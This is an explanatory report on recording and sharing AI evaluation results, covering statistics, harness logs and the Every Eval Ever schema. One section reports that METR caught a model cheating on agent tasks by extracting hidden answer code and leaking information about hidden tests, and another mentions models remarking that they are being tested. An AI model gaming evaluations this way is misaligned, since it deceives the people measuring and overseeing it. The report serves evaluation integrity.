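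The record also needs to include the benchmark's version, because benchmark makers correct faulty questions and replace old ones. The International Network recommends numbering versions in three parts, as software developers do, so that a change in the first part means a significant redesign and a change in the last means a bug fix.

Evaluators don't always use every item for the final score. They often adjust the prompt or the settings until the model performs well, and if they do this on the same questions that they later report, the score will flatter the model. The network therefore advises them to keep separate sets:

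- two to five items for a first look
- typically 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning
- the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported result

The final score on a benchmark of 500 questions might come from only 100 of them. Someone who doesn't know this will overestimate the score's precision and may compare it with a score on all 500. Evaluators should also list the settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge how hard they worked to get the best performance from each model.

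Limits on time, tokens and attempts belong in the record because a model that runs out of any of them looks like a model that failed. Attempts can be especially misleading. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem and gets five attempts at it. An evaluator could report any of these:

- The average over attempts is 30 percent.
- The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts, known as pass@5, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.
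- The share solved in at least three attempts out of five is 16 percent.

All three scores describe the same outputs, so a reader needs to know the number of attempts and the rule for combining them to interpret "83 percent."

### Graders, errors and excluded runs

When the grader is another language model, evaluators have to save its version, its prompt and its verdicts. Otherwise, if a later evaluation gives lower scores, nobody can tell whether the tested model got worse or the grader got stricter. Graders can also make systematic mistakes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a grader that counts refusals and misclassifies some of the outputs. Human reviewers can catch this by checking a sample of the outputs, but only if the evaluator has kept them.

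Fixed answer keys have errors too. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to NIST, the US standards agency, by researchers at Princeton University, describes the effect of grading errors in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. If the key wrongly marks a solved task as failed, an agent that was confident it had succeeded appears overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success. The researchers could exclude the other tasks because they had results for individual tasks.

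Sometimes the evaluator has to decide whether a run should count, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested on the same agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

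METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and four fail. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 43 percent if the evaluator leaves those runs out (three of seven), and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. In METR's data, leaving runs out also left several informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

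METR's three numbers differ in whether cheating runs are counted as failures, excluded, or counted as successes, so a format should record that choice next to the result. For each run, it should also record whether and how the evaluator detected cheating, so that readers who disagree with METR's rule can apply another one. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and a format should let evaluators record such a judgement too.

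An evaluator also has to decide how to count items that fail for technical reasons. If the connection to a model drops on 12 of 100 items, the evaluator can repeat them, leave them out or score them as wrong. A model that gets 80 of the other 88 right scores 91 percent if the 12 are left out and 80 percent if they count as wrong. The record should therefore give the number of items attempted, scored and excluded, with reasons for any exclusions.

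### How certain is 83 percent?

The number of items is also what a reader needs to judge the precision of a score. ISED uses the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. It gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, but not the formula. The numbers fit the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. With p for the share correct, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its centre and half-width are

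centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.83 and n = 100, the centre is 0.8178 and the half-width is 0.0733, so the interval runs from 0.7445 to 0.8911, or about 74 to 89 percent. It extends further below 83 percent than above it because the formula shifts the centre towards 50 percent, and this shift is larger when there are fewer items.

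The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 75.6 to 90.4 percent, so a record that contains an interval should also name the method and the confidence level. The number of correct answers and the number of items are more useful, since anyone can then compute an interval by any method. The score alone is not enough, because if 83 percent meant 830 of 1,000, the Wilson interval would be about 81 to 85 percent.

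A score of 83 out of 100 can mislead if the 100 answers don't come from 100 different questions. Suppose the evaluator asked 20 questions five times each. If the model nearly always gets similar results on all five attempts at a question, the repeats add little information about how it would do on new questions. The confidence interval should then use an n closer to 20, which gives a range of about 62 to 94 percent. Readers can see that questions were repeated only if the record includes a question identifier and an attempt number for each answer.

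ISED then compares scores of 83 and 87 and notes that their intervals overlap, so there may be no reason to think one model is better. Overlap is a rough guide, and results for individual items allow a sharper comparison when both models answered the same questions. Here, item results would not change the conclusion. In the case most favourable to the second model, it solves everything the first one solved plus four more questions. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would still all favour the same model one time in eight.

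These intervals treat the questions as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in it. If a model answered the same 83 of 100 questions correctly every time, its benchmark accuracy would be 83 percent with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain because other questions might have been harder.

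The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a ranking. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by running each question several times. They can often narrow it further with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, although this requires more assumptions.

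Keller and colleagues tested 22 models, which averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The averages don't show that, compared with the logic task, the models' performance on the table problems was more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more from one question to another. An analyst needs the result of every attempt at every question to separate these two kinds of variation.

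### What the harnesses save

Most evaluators will record whatever their harness saves by default, so the defaults matter more than any guidance. Three widely used harnesses differ considerably in what they save.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes one log for each task. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the top level has the task, the model and the settings, the aggregate results, the number of tokens used and a status that shows whether the run succeeded. The level below has every item with its input, output, target answer and score. If a run crashes, Inspect keeps the log and records the error in it. When the evaluator retries, Inspect creates a new log, reuses the finished items and keeps the same task identifier, so the two logs can be matched.

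Inspect logs can also record changes made after a run. Evaluators sometimes correct a score or discard a faulty item, and an unexplained correction looks much like manipulation. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, anyone who marks an item as invalid has to supply a time and can add a name and a reason. The log can also record settings changed during the run. If an evaluator lifts the time limit halfway through, for example, the log can show that the early and late items ran under different rules. Commands listed in UK AISI's *inspect log* let users exclude items from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts. These choices roughly correspond to two of METR's three treatments of cheating.

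The main gap in Inspect's default log is in its record of raw exchanges with the model's provider. To save space, Inspect keeps the exact request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, though it still saves the prompts and answers in its own format. If a provider changed something in the middle of a long run, the evidence might be in the discarded responses. An evaluator can keep all the raw requests and responses by setting one option before the run, but can't recover discarded ones afterwards.

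EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness saves much less by default. It prints a table of scores on the screen and writes no results file unless the user names an output folder. That file contains the scores and their standard errors, the version of each task, the model's settings and the identifier of the harness's code. Saving the prompts and outputs for individual items requires a further option. Someone who uses neither option has to repeat the whole run to find out why a score looks odd.

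HELM writes a folder of files for each run. One describes the test, the prompt format and the metrics. Another contains the requests to the model and its responses, and others contain the scores for each item and for the run as a whole. Batzner and colleagues used the saved responses to find empty Pythia outputs that HELM had scored as wrong answers.

| | Inspect | EleutherAI's harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
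| Files by default | One log per task | None | A folder per run |
| Prompts and outputs for each item | Yes | Only on request | Yes |
| A notable gap | Most raw exchanges with the provider | Everything the user doesn't ask for | Empty outputs from a fault can pass as wrong answers |

Batzner and colleagues describe the three result formats as incompatible and have written converters that translate each into their common schema. A converter can rename fields, but it can't restore information that was never saved, such as the prompt.

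### Transcripts of agent runs

The record of a multiple-choice question fits in a few lines. An agent that repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and its record is a transcript of everything it wrote, every tool it used and what each returned. The final score shows only whether the repair worked. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI, describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. The Princeton researchers found from the τ-bench transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the accuracy scores could not have shown.

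Transcripts can become very large. At each step the harness usually sends the model the entire conversation so far, so a log of every request repeats the earlier messages. If every step adds the same amount of text, a run of 100 steps produces 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of text, of which only 100 are new. Inspect now stores repeated messages once. Together with better compression, this makes logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, according to UK AISI. The change is a drawback for anyone who archives logs, because older versions of Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts, can't read the condensed files.

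Transcripts have no common format, although the main formats have similar parts. Inspect stores an agent run as an item with a list of messages and a more detailed list of events. It moves images and long passages that occur more than once into attachments, which a program must put back to read the events in full. Every Eval Ever nests tool calls inside the messages and puts the configuration of the tools and the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works) in the aggregate record. Docent, an analysis program from the research organisation Transluce, uses its own structure, AgentRun. A function documented in Transluce's *Inspect* converts Inspect logs into this structure.

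| Format | Main purpose | How it stores an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Recording a run as it happens | Messages, plus a detailed list of events |
| Every Eval Ever | Sharing results from many sources | Messages with tool calls inside them |
| Docent's AgentRun | Analysing transcripts | Its own objects, converted from sources such as Inspect |

The Inspect log is probably the best starting point of the three for recording, because it contains the most detail and the others can import it. However, it is the format of one harness, and its documentation advises reading it through Inspect's own software because the underlying files vary.

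Even a complete transcript may lack the model's reasoning. In the Provider Adapter runs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's system preserved the reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize could not read. METR, by contrast, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. Transcripts with and without reasoning can follow the same schema, so a field for the evaluator's type of access would prevent an auditor from taking missing reasoning as a sign that the model didn't reason.

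### What official guidance asks for

Two voluntary public documents set out what evaluators should record. One is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. CAISI, a centre at NIST, released a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. It has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

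The draft advises evaluators to document the test settings, track their results and state the uncertainty. It also suggests they consider publishing results for individual items alongside the averages, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The International Network builds on that draft and is more specific about records. Evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it, together with:

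- the model version and the provider
- the identifier of the exact evaluation code
- the prompt templates, sampling settings and scoring settings
- the purpose of each run, such as debugging, tuning or the final test

The last item is easy to overlook. An evaluator may produce dozens of logs while fixing a test, and a year later a colleague could mistake a debugging run for a real result. The network also wants evaluators to report when a model's output mentions that it is being tested, since the model might behave differently in ordinary use.

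Both documents are prose, with no list of field names that a program could check, so an evaluator could follow the advice to record the provider by writing "Azure", "Microsoft" or "cloud API". The network's guide excludes agent evaluations, though it says many of its practices apply to them. This is a large omission because the hardest recording problems, including the METR and ARC-AGI-3 cases, come from agents. The network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

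The Princeton researchers also argue that the NIST draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects reliability, including whether it succeeds consistently. For example, two agents could both average 70 percent on ten tasks, one by always solving the same seven and the other by having a 70 percent chance on each. A single run can't distinguish them. But a company could safely use the first agent on the seven tasks it can do, while the second would solve any given task five times in a row only 17 percent of the time.

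*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* would make repeated runs of each task a basic requirement. It acknowledges that the NIST draft lists the number of trials per item among the settings, but objects that the draft treats repetition mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They describe these findings as preliminary and acknowledge that they used few benchmarks.

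The researchers are right that one run is little evidence of consistency, but repeating runs can be expensive. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so five runs would have cost about $130,000. Requiring repetition everywhere would exclude many independent evaluators from the most expensive tests. A record format can support both single and repeated runs if it stores the outcome of each attempt separately and gives the number of attempts, even when that number is one.

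## A shared file format for exchanging results

Every Eval Ever defines a list of named fields that a program can check, which the official guidance does not. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched the format in February 2026. Batzner and colleagues describe the current version, 0.2.2, in their June 2026 paper, and the coalition was still collecting comments on that version in July. Evaluators can run tests in their existing harness and convert the logs afterwards.

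The designers gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110. A field had to meet three conditions to be included: at least one existing harness or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other evaluators to be able to report it. The first condition keeps the format realistic, but it also prevents a detail that nobody publishes yet from having its own field.

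### The blocks of a record

A record is a JSON file that describes one run of one model. Its source block gives the organisation behind the result and that organisation's relationship to the model's developer, such as first party or third party. It also records whether someone ran and logged the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.

The model block records the model's name, written as developer/model, and how the evaluator accessed it. The inference_platform field identifies a remote service, and the inference_engine field identifies software on the evaluator's own machines, including its version.

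Each result stores its own generation settings, because one record can contain several results. These settings include the temperature, the maximum number of tokens and, for agents, the tools, limits and sandbox.

The results block has one entry per metric. Every entry has to state whether lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic output but poor on a coding test. An entry can also give the range, a confidence interval and, if a language model did the grading, that model and its prompt. For ratings such as low, medium and high, the contributor enters 1, 2 or 3 and lists the level names.

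Suppose a researcher reruns LLaMA 65B on the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, gets 48.8 again and files the result on 1 June 2026. The top level of the record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Required | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | Yes | 0.2.2 |
| evaluation_id | Yes | mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1780272000 |
| retrieved_timestamp | Yes | 1780272000 (1 June 2026, in seconds since 1970) |
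| evaluation_timestamp | No | When the test ran |
| source_metadata | Yes | Evaluation run, third party, the researcher's university |
| eval_library | Yes | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version |
| model_info | Yes | meta/llama-65b and the local engine |
| evaluation_results | Yes | One entry, for MMLU |
| detailed_evaluation_results | No | Location, checksum and row count of the item file |

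The entry for MMLU has four required parts: the name of the evaluation, the source of the questions, the meaning of the metric (here, higher is better) and the score, 48.8. The generation settings are optional and could record the five solved examples in the prompt, which EleutherAI's converter stores in a field for additional details.

The schema doesn't require a description of the grading rule, although that rule caused most of the gap between 48.8 and 63.7. Readers have to work it out from the harness and its version. Version 0.2.0 had no field even for the harness, so 0.2.2 is a clear improvement.

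### The item file

An optional second file lists each question's prompt, output and score on one line. The main record and the second file share an identifier in their names. The main record contains the second file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so anyone can detect a later change to that file.

If the harness had selected answer D to the question about the financial crisis, the line for that question would contain the prompt, the correct answer A, the model's answer D, a note on where the converter found that answer, and a score of 0. Other required fields identify the run, the model, the evaluation and the question, and classify the exchange as single-turn, multi-turn or agentic. Single-turn lines have one output, while the other two types have a list of messages. Token counts, timings and error messages are optional.

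Each line repeats the main record's evaluation_id, which links it to the run but not to a particular metric. If the harness reports two kinds of accuracy, one adjusted for answer length and one unadjusted, every question gets two lines. The reliable way to tell them apart is a second identifier, evaluation_result_id, which the schema makes optional in both files. Without it, an analyst has to match lines to metrics by the evaluation's name, which may be "MMLU" for both.

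### Incomplete and duplicate records

The maintainers accept partial records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. For example, contributors must fill in eval_library, which identifies the evaluation harness, but they may enter "unknown" for both its name and version.

Missing values are also hard to interpret. The LLaMA record has no temperature because the harness compared probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. Another record might have no temperature because nobody reported it. Batzner and colleagues want contributors to mark unknown settings explicitly, but according to EvalEval's *Review summary*, the project had yet to decide in July whether "unknown" suits every kind of field.

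The top level of a record allows only predefined fields, so a file with a misspelled or invented field there fails validation. The slots for additional details accept anything, which lets contributors preserve information that the designers didn't foresee. However, a setting stored there under three spellings is nearly as hard to search as free text.

Each run gets its own random identifier, because the designers concluded that no fixed set of parameters reliably identifies an evaluation. Two runs with the same model, benchmark and temperature may still differ in some way nobody recorded. Random identifiers allow duplicates, so if two contributors copy LLaMA's 63.7 from the same blog post, the database gets two records. A validator warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them, and an analyst who averages both copies with the 48.8 gets 58.7 instead of 56.3.

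Keeping possible duplicates seems the right choice for an archive, since analysts can remove a copy more easily than they can recover a run that someone wrongly deleted as a duplicate. But every analyst now has to remove the copies, and two analysts may do it differently. The project plans to publish standard tools for this. It has also had the opposite problem, when a bug gave files for two different benchmarks, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the same name.

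### What converters have to guess

Besides the converters for Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, contributors have added others for public leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified and ARC Prize's. Most of the work is finding the right value in a log and copying it. Where the log has no clear value, the converter has to guess:

| Harness | Question | The converter's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Was this an agent run? | Yes if the messages include a tool's output |
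| HELM | When did the test run? | Time of the earliest request, or else the time of conversion |
| HELM | Which service ran the model? | Look it up in HELM's registry, or else infer it |
| EleutherAI's | What range can the score have? | Look it up in a list of known metrics, or else leave it blank |
| EleutherAI's | What did the model score on an item with no numeric score? | 0.0, marked wrong |

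Most of these rules are reasonable, but they can mislead. If an agent had tools but answered without using them, its run looks like a single-turn test. If the requests in a 2023 HELM run have no timestamps, the run is given the date it was converted, perhaps in 2026.

The zero is the worst of them because it changes a result. Suppose EleutherAI's harness scores 90 of 100 items, marks 72 correct, and averages only the items it scored. The main record then contains the 80 percent from the harness's summary, but an analyst who averages the item file gets 72 percent, because the converter recorded the ten missing scores as wrong answers. It would be safer to leave the score empty and explain why in the schema's existing error field.

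The converter for EleutherAI's harness also reconstructs the model's answer to a multiple-choice question by taking the option with the highest total log probability, which may not be the option the harness graded. Suppose answer A has two tokens and a total log probability of −4, and answer B has four tokens and a total of −6. The converter picks A, but B has the higher average per token (−1.5 against −2). If the harness graded by the average and B is correct, the item file will show the wrong answer A next to a score of 1.

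After conversion, contributors can validate the files on their own computers, then submit them to the database on Hugging Face, where a bot repeats the checks. The bot checks for required fields, correct types and permitted values, and for any item file named in the record. A maintainer reviews the submission before accepting it. None of the automatic checks that Batzner and colleagues describe would catch the two errors above, though a program could easily compare the average of the item scores with the main score.

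### What the database contains

By 4 May 2026, contributors had supplied more than 200,000 aggregate results drawn from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is somewhat too high, since the list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and also includes "Human".

About 71 percent of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and another 12 percent from Hugging Face. The database is therefore mainly a collection of published scores with whatever details their authors happened to include. For each of the 31 formats, Batzner and colleagues calculated how often a field was filled in, and then averaged over the formats:

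| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Model's number of parameters | 3% |

These averages give a format with 40 rows as much weight as one with 160,000. If each row counts equally, the platform is unknown or unreported in 98 percent of cases, according to the paper, or 99 percent according to the sum of its detailed breakdown. Averaging over formats and counting rows can give very different results. For example, if one format has 900 rows that never name the platform and another has 100 rows that always do, the average over formats is 50 percent, but only 10 percent of all rows name the platform.

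IBM Research reports that "model providers" named the platform 2 percent of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25 percent of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is an average over rows and the second is an average over formats. Providers also aren't responsible for most of the gaps, since most of the rows come from academic papers.

Some blanks are also legitimate, because a local run has an engine instead of a platform, and a test based on probabilities needs no temperature. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* therefore counts only the settings that apply to each result. The paper is part of Evaluation Cards, a companion project that combines these records with descriptions of models and benchmarks. Even so, 78 percent of results have at least one applicable setting undisclosed, most often the output length.

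Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed prices. They assume 230,000 evaluations of 1,000 questions each, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. With a cheap model and no model grading the answers, each evaluation costs $0.018 and the total is about $4,100, which they consider unrealistic. With an expensive model and 60 percent more tokens for grading, each costs $1.60 and the total is about $368,000. Neither total includes the factors that make agent tests expensive, and a single test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost six times the lower total.

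### Perplexity, per token and per word

The database also contains scores that share a name but measure different things. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They add up the model's loss over the text, which is the sum of −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then they divide by the length of the text and take the exponential. With L for the total loss, T for the number of tokens and W for the number of words,

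token perplexity = e^(L/T)

word perplexity = e^(L/W).

The scripts published with GPTQ, a compression method, divide by tokens. EleutherAI's harness divides by words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues compared the two for uncompressed models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

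If someone compressed Llama-2-7B, measured a perplexity of 8.79 with EleutherAI's harness and compared it with a published 5.47, they would conclude that compression had raised perplexity by 61 percent, when it might have had no effect.

The two measures can be converted into each other if the loss is the same. Taking logarithms gives L = T × ln(token perplexity) and also L = W × ln(word perplexity). Setting these equal and solving gives

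word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(T/W).

The exponent is the average number of tokens per word, which depends on how a model splits text, so no single conversion works for all models. If two models have a word perplexity of 9, but the first uses 1.2 tokens per word and the second uses 1.4, their token perplexities are 6.2 and 4.8. The second looks better only because it splits words into smaller pieces.

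The formula also casts some doubt on the comparison itself. Batzner and colleagues state that the total loss is identical in both columns. If so, the exponent must be ln 12.29 / ln 10.86 = 1.05 for OPT and ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 = 1.28 for Llama. But 1.05 looks low for ordinary English, where punctuation and rare words usually take extra tokens. The two programs may also differ in something else that affects the loss, such as how much preceding text the model sees. A record with the total loss and both counts would let readers check whether the losses match and compute every version of perplexity.

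Every Eval Ever doesn't require those numbers, but it uses separate names for the different kinds of perplexity. The converter preserves EleutherAI's labels for word and byte perplexity. Contributors entered the GPTQ results by hand and labelled them as token-level. This works as long as contributors know which kind of perplexity they have.

### Rerunning HELM

Item files let researchers find out why two runs disagree. In the HELM rerun that exposed Pythia's empty answers, Batzner and colleagues made 42 comparisons, covering three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks each. They matched questions by sample_hash, a code computed from the prompt and the correct answer, so identical questions get the same code wherever they appear in the file.

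Three comparisons failed, all on Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs had 1,000 questions with the same position numbers, but they had no questions in common. HELM draws its questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed to make the draw repeatable. An update to pandas, a common data-processing library, had changed the order of the table's rows, so the same seed produced a different selection of products. Matching by position number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning. The schema nevertheless requires only sample_id, which may be just a position number, and makes the hash optional. Requiring the hash whenever the prompt is available would probably prevent more errors than any other small change to the item file.

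On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores agreed for each model. HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

because they can both succeed or both fail. Agreement of 92 percent corresponds to p of about 0.04 (or 0.96) if all questions are equally hard, and variation in difficulty pushes agreement higher. So the figure is compatible with chance alone. It isn't a clean test, though, because the published files contain one answer per question and the rerun produced five.

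The Every Eval Ever files showed that Pythia's answers were empty, but the researchers had to go back to HELM's older logs to find out why, which is a good reason to keep the original logs after conversion. Those logs showed that the model had produced text, but every answer began with a line break. HELM treated the line break as a signal to stop and cut everything after it. The published run had gone through a commercial service, Together.ai, while the rerun used a local copy of the model.

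Researchers can also use item files to estimate how hard each question is. Batzner and colleagues did this for three benchmarks with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the AI model and b the difficulty of the question. They conclude that the questions in Wordle Arena, a word game, are generally harder than those in GPQA Diamond. That comparison is shakier than it looks, because adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They fitted each benchmark separately, so the zero point on each scale depends on which models took that test. Comparing difficulties across benchmarks requires models that took both, or some other common reference.

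### The price of a scaffold

Agent results should include cost as well as accuracy. GPT-5.4 got equal scores on CocoaBench with the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but the full test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. A third scaffold, Cocoa Agent, cost $342 and scored lower.

Scaffolds can also reverse a ranking. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. The database includes these results for two versions of Claude Opus:

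| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |

Opus 4.1 scores higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 scores much higher with Claude Code. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, which would mean 23 correct answers against 19 with CORE-Agent and 35 against 19 with Claude Code. The first difference may well be chance, but the second is much harder to attribute to chance. A leaderboard that listed only each model's best score would not show how the gap between the models changes with the agent.

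The schema has no dedicated field for the cost of a run, so these figures come from the additional details. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that a future version should make cost easier to derive. Storing token counts would help more than storing dollar amounts, since prices change.

### What reviewers object to

EvalEval's July review of version 0.2.2 listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. The metric identifier received the most comments. Addressing several of the objections would require changing the format's structure.

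Some systems combine several models, such as a router that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A record has room for only one model, so the evaluator has to name one of them or invent a name for the combination. The reply to this objection was that the project will add support when it rebuilds the schema from separate modules. Agents that delegate work to other models have the same problem.

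Another reviewer complained that HELM's "Mean win rate", which summarises a whole suite of tests, is stored in the same way as the scores for individual benchmarks, so the reviewer's software can't reliably distinguish them. Suppose a model scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 on three benchmarks and has a mean win rate of 0.90. A program that averages every entry gets 0.675 instead of 0.60. The reviewer proposed a flag for such summaries. Someone replied by asking whether every score in the main record isn't already an aggregate. That is true, but the reviewer was concerned with scores that combine several benchmarks. A later commenter gave the example of Global MMLU Lite, which has a score for each language and an average over all of them, and suggested nesting the parts under the whole. Nesting would be better than a flag, because it would also show which scores went into the average.

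Reviewers also asked why the source block describes the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer but not to the benchmark's makers, who may want their test to look difficult or important. One suggested listing the names of the evaluator, developer, benchmark maker and contributor so that a program could work out the relationships, but admitted that contributors wouldn't spell the names consistently. Contributors have used the existing relationship field inconsistently. A proposed fix for results from LLM Stats, a website that collects scores from elsewhere, would base the relationship on whoever ran the test and list LLM Stats only as the collector.

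### Who uses it

Hugging Face launched its own system for sharing scores in the same month as Every Eval Ever. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) presents the system as an alternative to leaderboards whose workings outsiders can't see. The makers of a benchmark publish a file in Inspect's format that describes how to run the benchmark. Scores go into small files stored with each model, and Hugging Face shows them on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can propose a score for any model.

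A Community Evals entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value. EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* shows an entry for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a value of 96.8 and a free-text note, "8-shot CoT", that describes the prompt. EvalEval has a converter that turns its own records into such entries, each with a link back to the full record. Readers see the score where they choose a model and can follow the link for the settings. The converter supports MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K.

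Before proposing anything, the converter looks for existing scores on the same dataset and task. If it finds a different value, it reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person. The comparison ignores the harness, so two correct but different scores from different harnesses would count as a conflict. Model developers can also hide results on their own pages, so a page may not show every unfavourable score, but the full record stays in EvalEval's database.

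Hugging Face and EvalEval use "verified" to mean different things. On Hugging Face, a verified badge is supposed to prove that others can reproduce the result. On EvalEval's site, a verified checkmark means that the data came through the organisation's own account, so a company could earn one for a score nobody else can reproduce.

Drupal, an open-source project that makes software for running websites, chose Every Eval Ever because four of its AI projects had begun to store test results in incompatible formats. The developers decided to keep those formats and have each project translate its results into version 0.2.2 of the shared schema. According to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they first wanted a top-level field for Drupal's own metadata, but the schema doesn't allow new fields there, so they put the metadata in the additional details. A trial conversion worked from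 end to end, but the converters for the individual projects were still planned or in progress in May 2026, so Drupal had adopted the format more in principle than in daily use.

Every Eval Ever covers results, but Drupal also needed formats for test questions, scoring rules and the prompts of grader models. Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* documents separate schemas for these. The developers want a version number on every scoring rule because a change to a grader's code can silently change the scores of every evaluation that uses that grader.

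They also considered OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data from running software. It has a set of agreed names for AI systems, such as gen_ai.request.model for the model and gen_ai.usage.input_tokens for the length of the prompt. Drupal's developers regard it as the closest thing to a common standard for data from live systems, but they see "no clear winner", because popular agent tools each do it differently. Their own monitoring module sends OpenTelemetry data with names that don't follow the convention. Telemetry could only partly replace an evaluation format, because it records what a system did and how many tokens it used, while an evaluation record also needs the correct answer, the score and the meaning of the metric. A converter could copy the token counts from telemetry into an evaluation record.

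There is no sign that any frontier laboratory submits records itself. Batzner and colleagues don't list OpenAI or Anthropic among the source organisations. They do list Google DeepMind, with 108 of more than 200,000 runs, but an organisation can be listed without having sent anything. ARC Prize is listed with 1,020 runs, and a contributor's program can read those from its public leaderboard.

To attract private data, EvalEval used its guide for contributors to announce a competition at the ACL 2026 conference with a track for converting proprietary results. It offered co-authorship of a paper to those who qualified. This is a good incentive for academics, but a weak one for a company that would have to disclose how it tested its models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, points out that many of OpenAI's published results for GPT-5 don't include the number of trials or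 how the company ran the test. Outsiders can copy such a score into a record, but they have to leave the fields for those details empty.

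## Naming models, benchmarks and metrics so that results can be compared

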